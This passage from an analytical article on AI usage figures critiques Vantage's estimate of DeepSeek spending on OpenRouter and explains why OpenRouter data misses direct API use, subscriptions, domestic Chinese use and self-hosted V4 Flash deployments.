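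Vantage's estimates for OpenRouter have a similar weakness. For August 26, they put spending on DeepSeek's own servers at $598,000, about 3.5% of the platform's $17 million that day, with 4.7% of the tokens. That is an average of $0.68 per million tokens. When DeepSeek raised its prices on August 17, V4 Flash's uncached input went from $0.14 to $0.22 per million tokens, or $0.44 at peak times. Some of the traffic was for V4 Pro, which cost more, but an average that high suggests Vantage doesn't fully account for cache hits. The estimate also leaves out DeepSeek's models on other companies' servers, so it can't be used as the developer's share of spending.

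### What OpenRouter leaves out

Most use of AI models does not go through OpenRouter. In late 2025, OpenAI's API was processing about 8.6 trillion tokens a day and OpenRouter about 1 trillion, according to a16z's *State of AI*. V4 Flash averaged 0.49 trillion tokens a day on OpenRouter in the week of May 18–24, about 6% of OpenAI's API volume in late 2025.

OpenRouter's figures make American models look less used than they are, because they leave out use through other channels. JDN points out that OpenAI never ranked first on OpenRouter in the twelve months it studied, probably because customers mostly buy its models from OpenAI. Many companies also get their models from Anthropic, Google or a large cloud provider, and the figures exclude subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, including the coding plans.

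DeepSeek's direct customers and the users of its free app are also missing, and TechNode cautioned that V4 Flash's August totals don't measure DeepSeek's worldwide use.

The largest gap in OpenRouter's data may be use inside China. SUFE discusses a figure of 140 trillion tokens a day for domestic use in March, when OpenRouter was handling about 27 trillion a week. If both counts are accurate, China's domestic use was about 36 times OpenRouter's, and most of it presumably went to Chinese models. Chinese models' share on OpenRouter is therefore a poor guide to their share worldwide, which could be higher or lower.

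OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood* describes them as mostly cost-conscious independent developers and startups, with fewer large companies.

Companies that run V4 Flash on their own servers are the hardest users to count. They can download the weights without an account and don't have to report their usage to anyone. They also pay for chips and electricity instead of tokens, so they would be missing from spending figures too.
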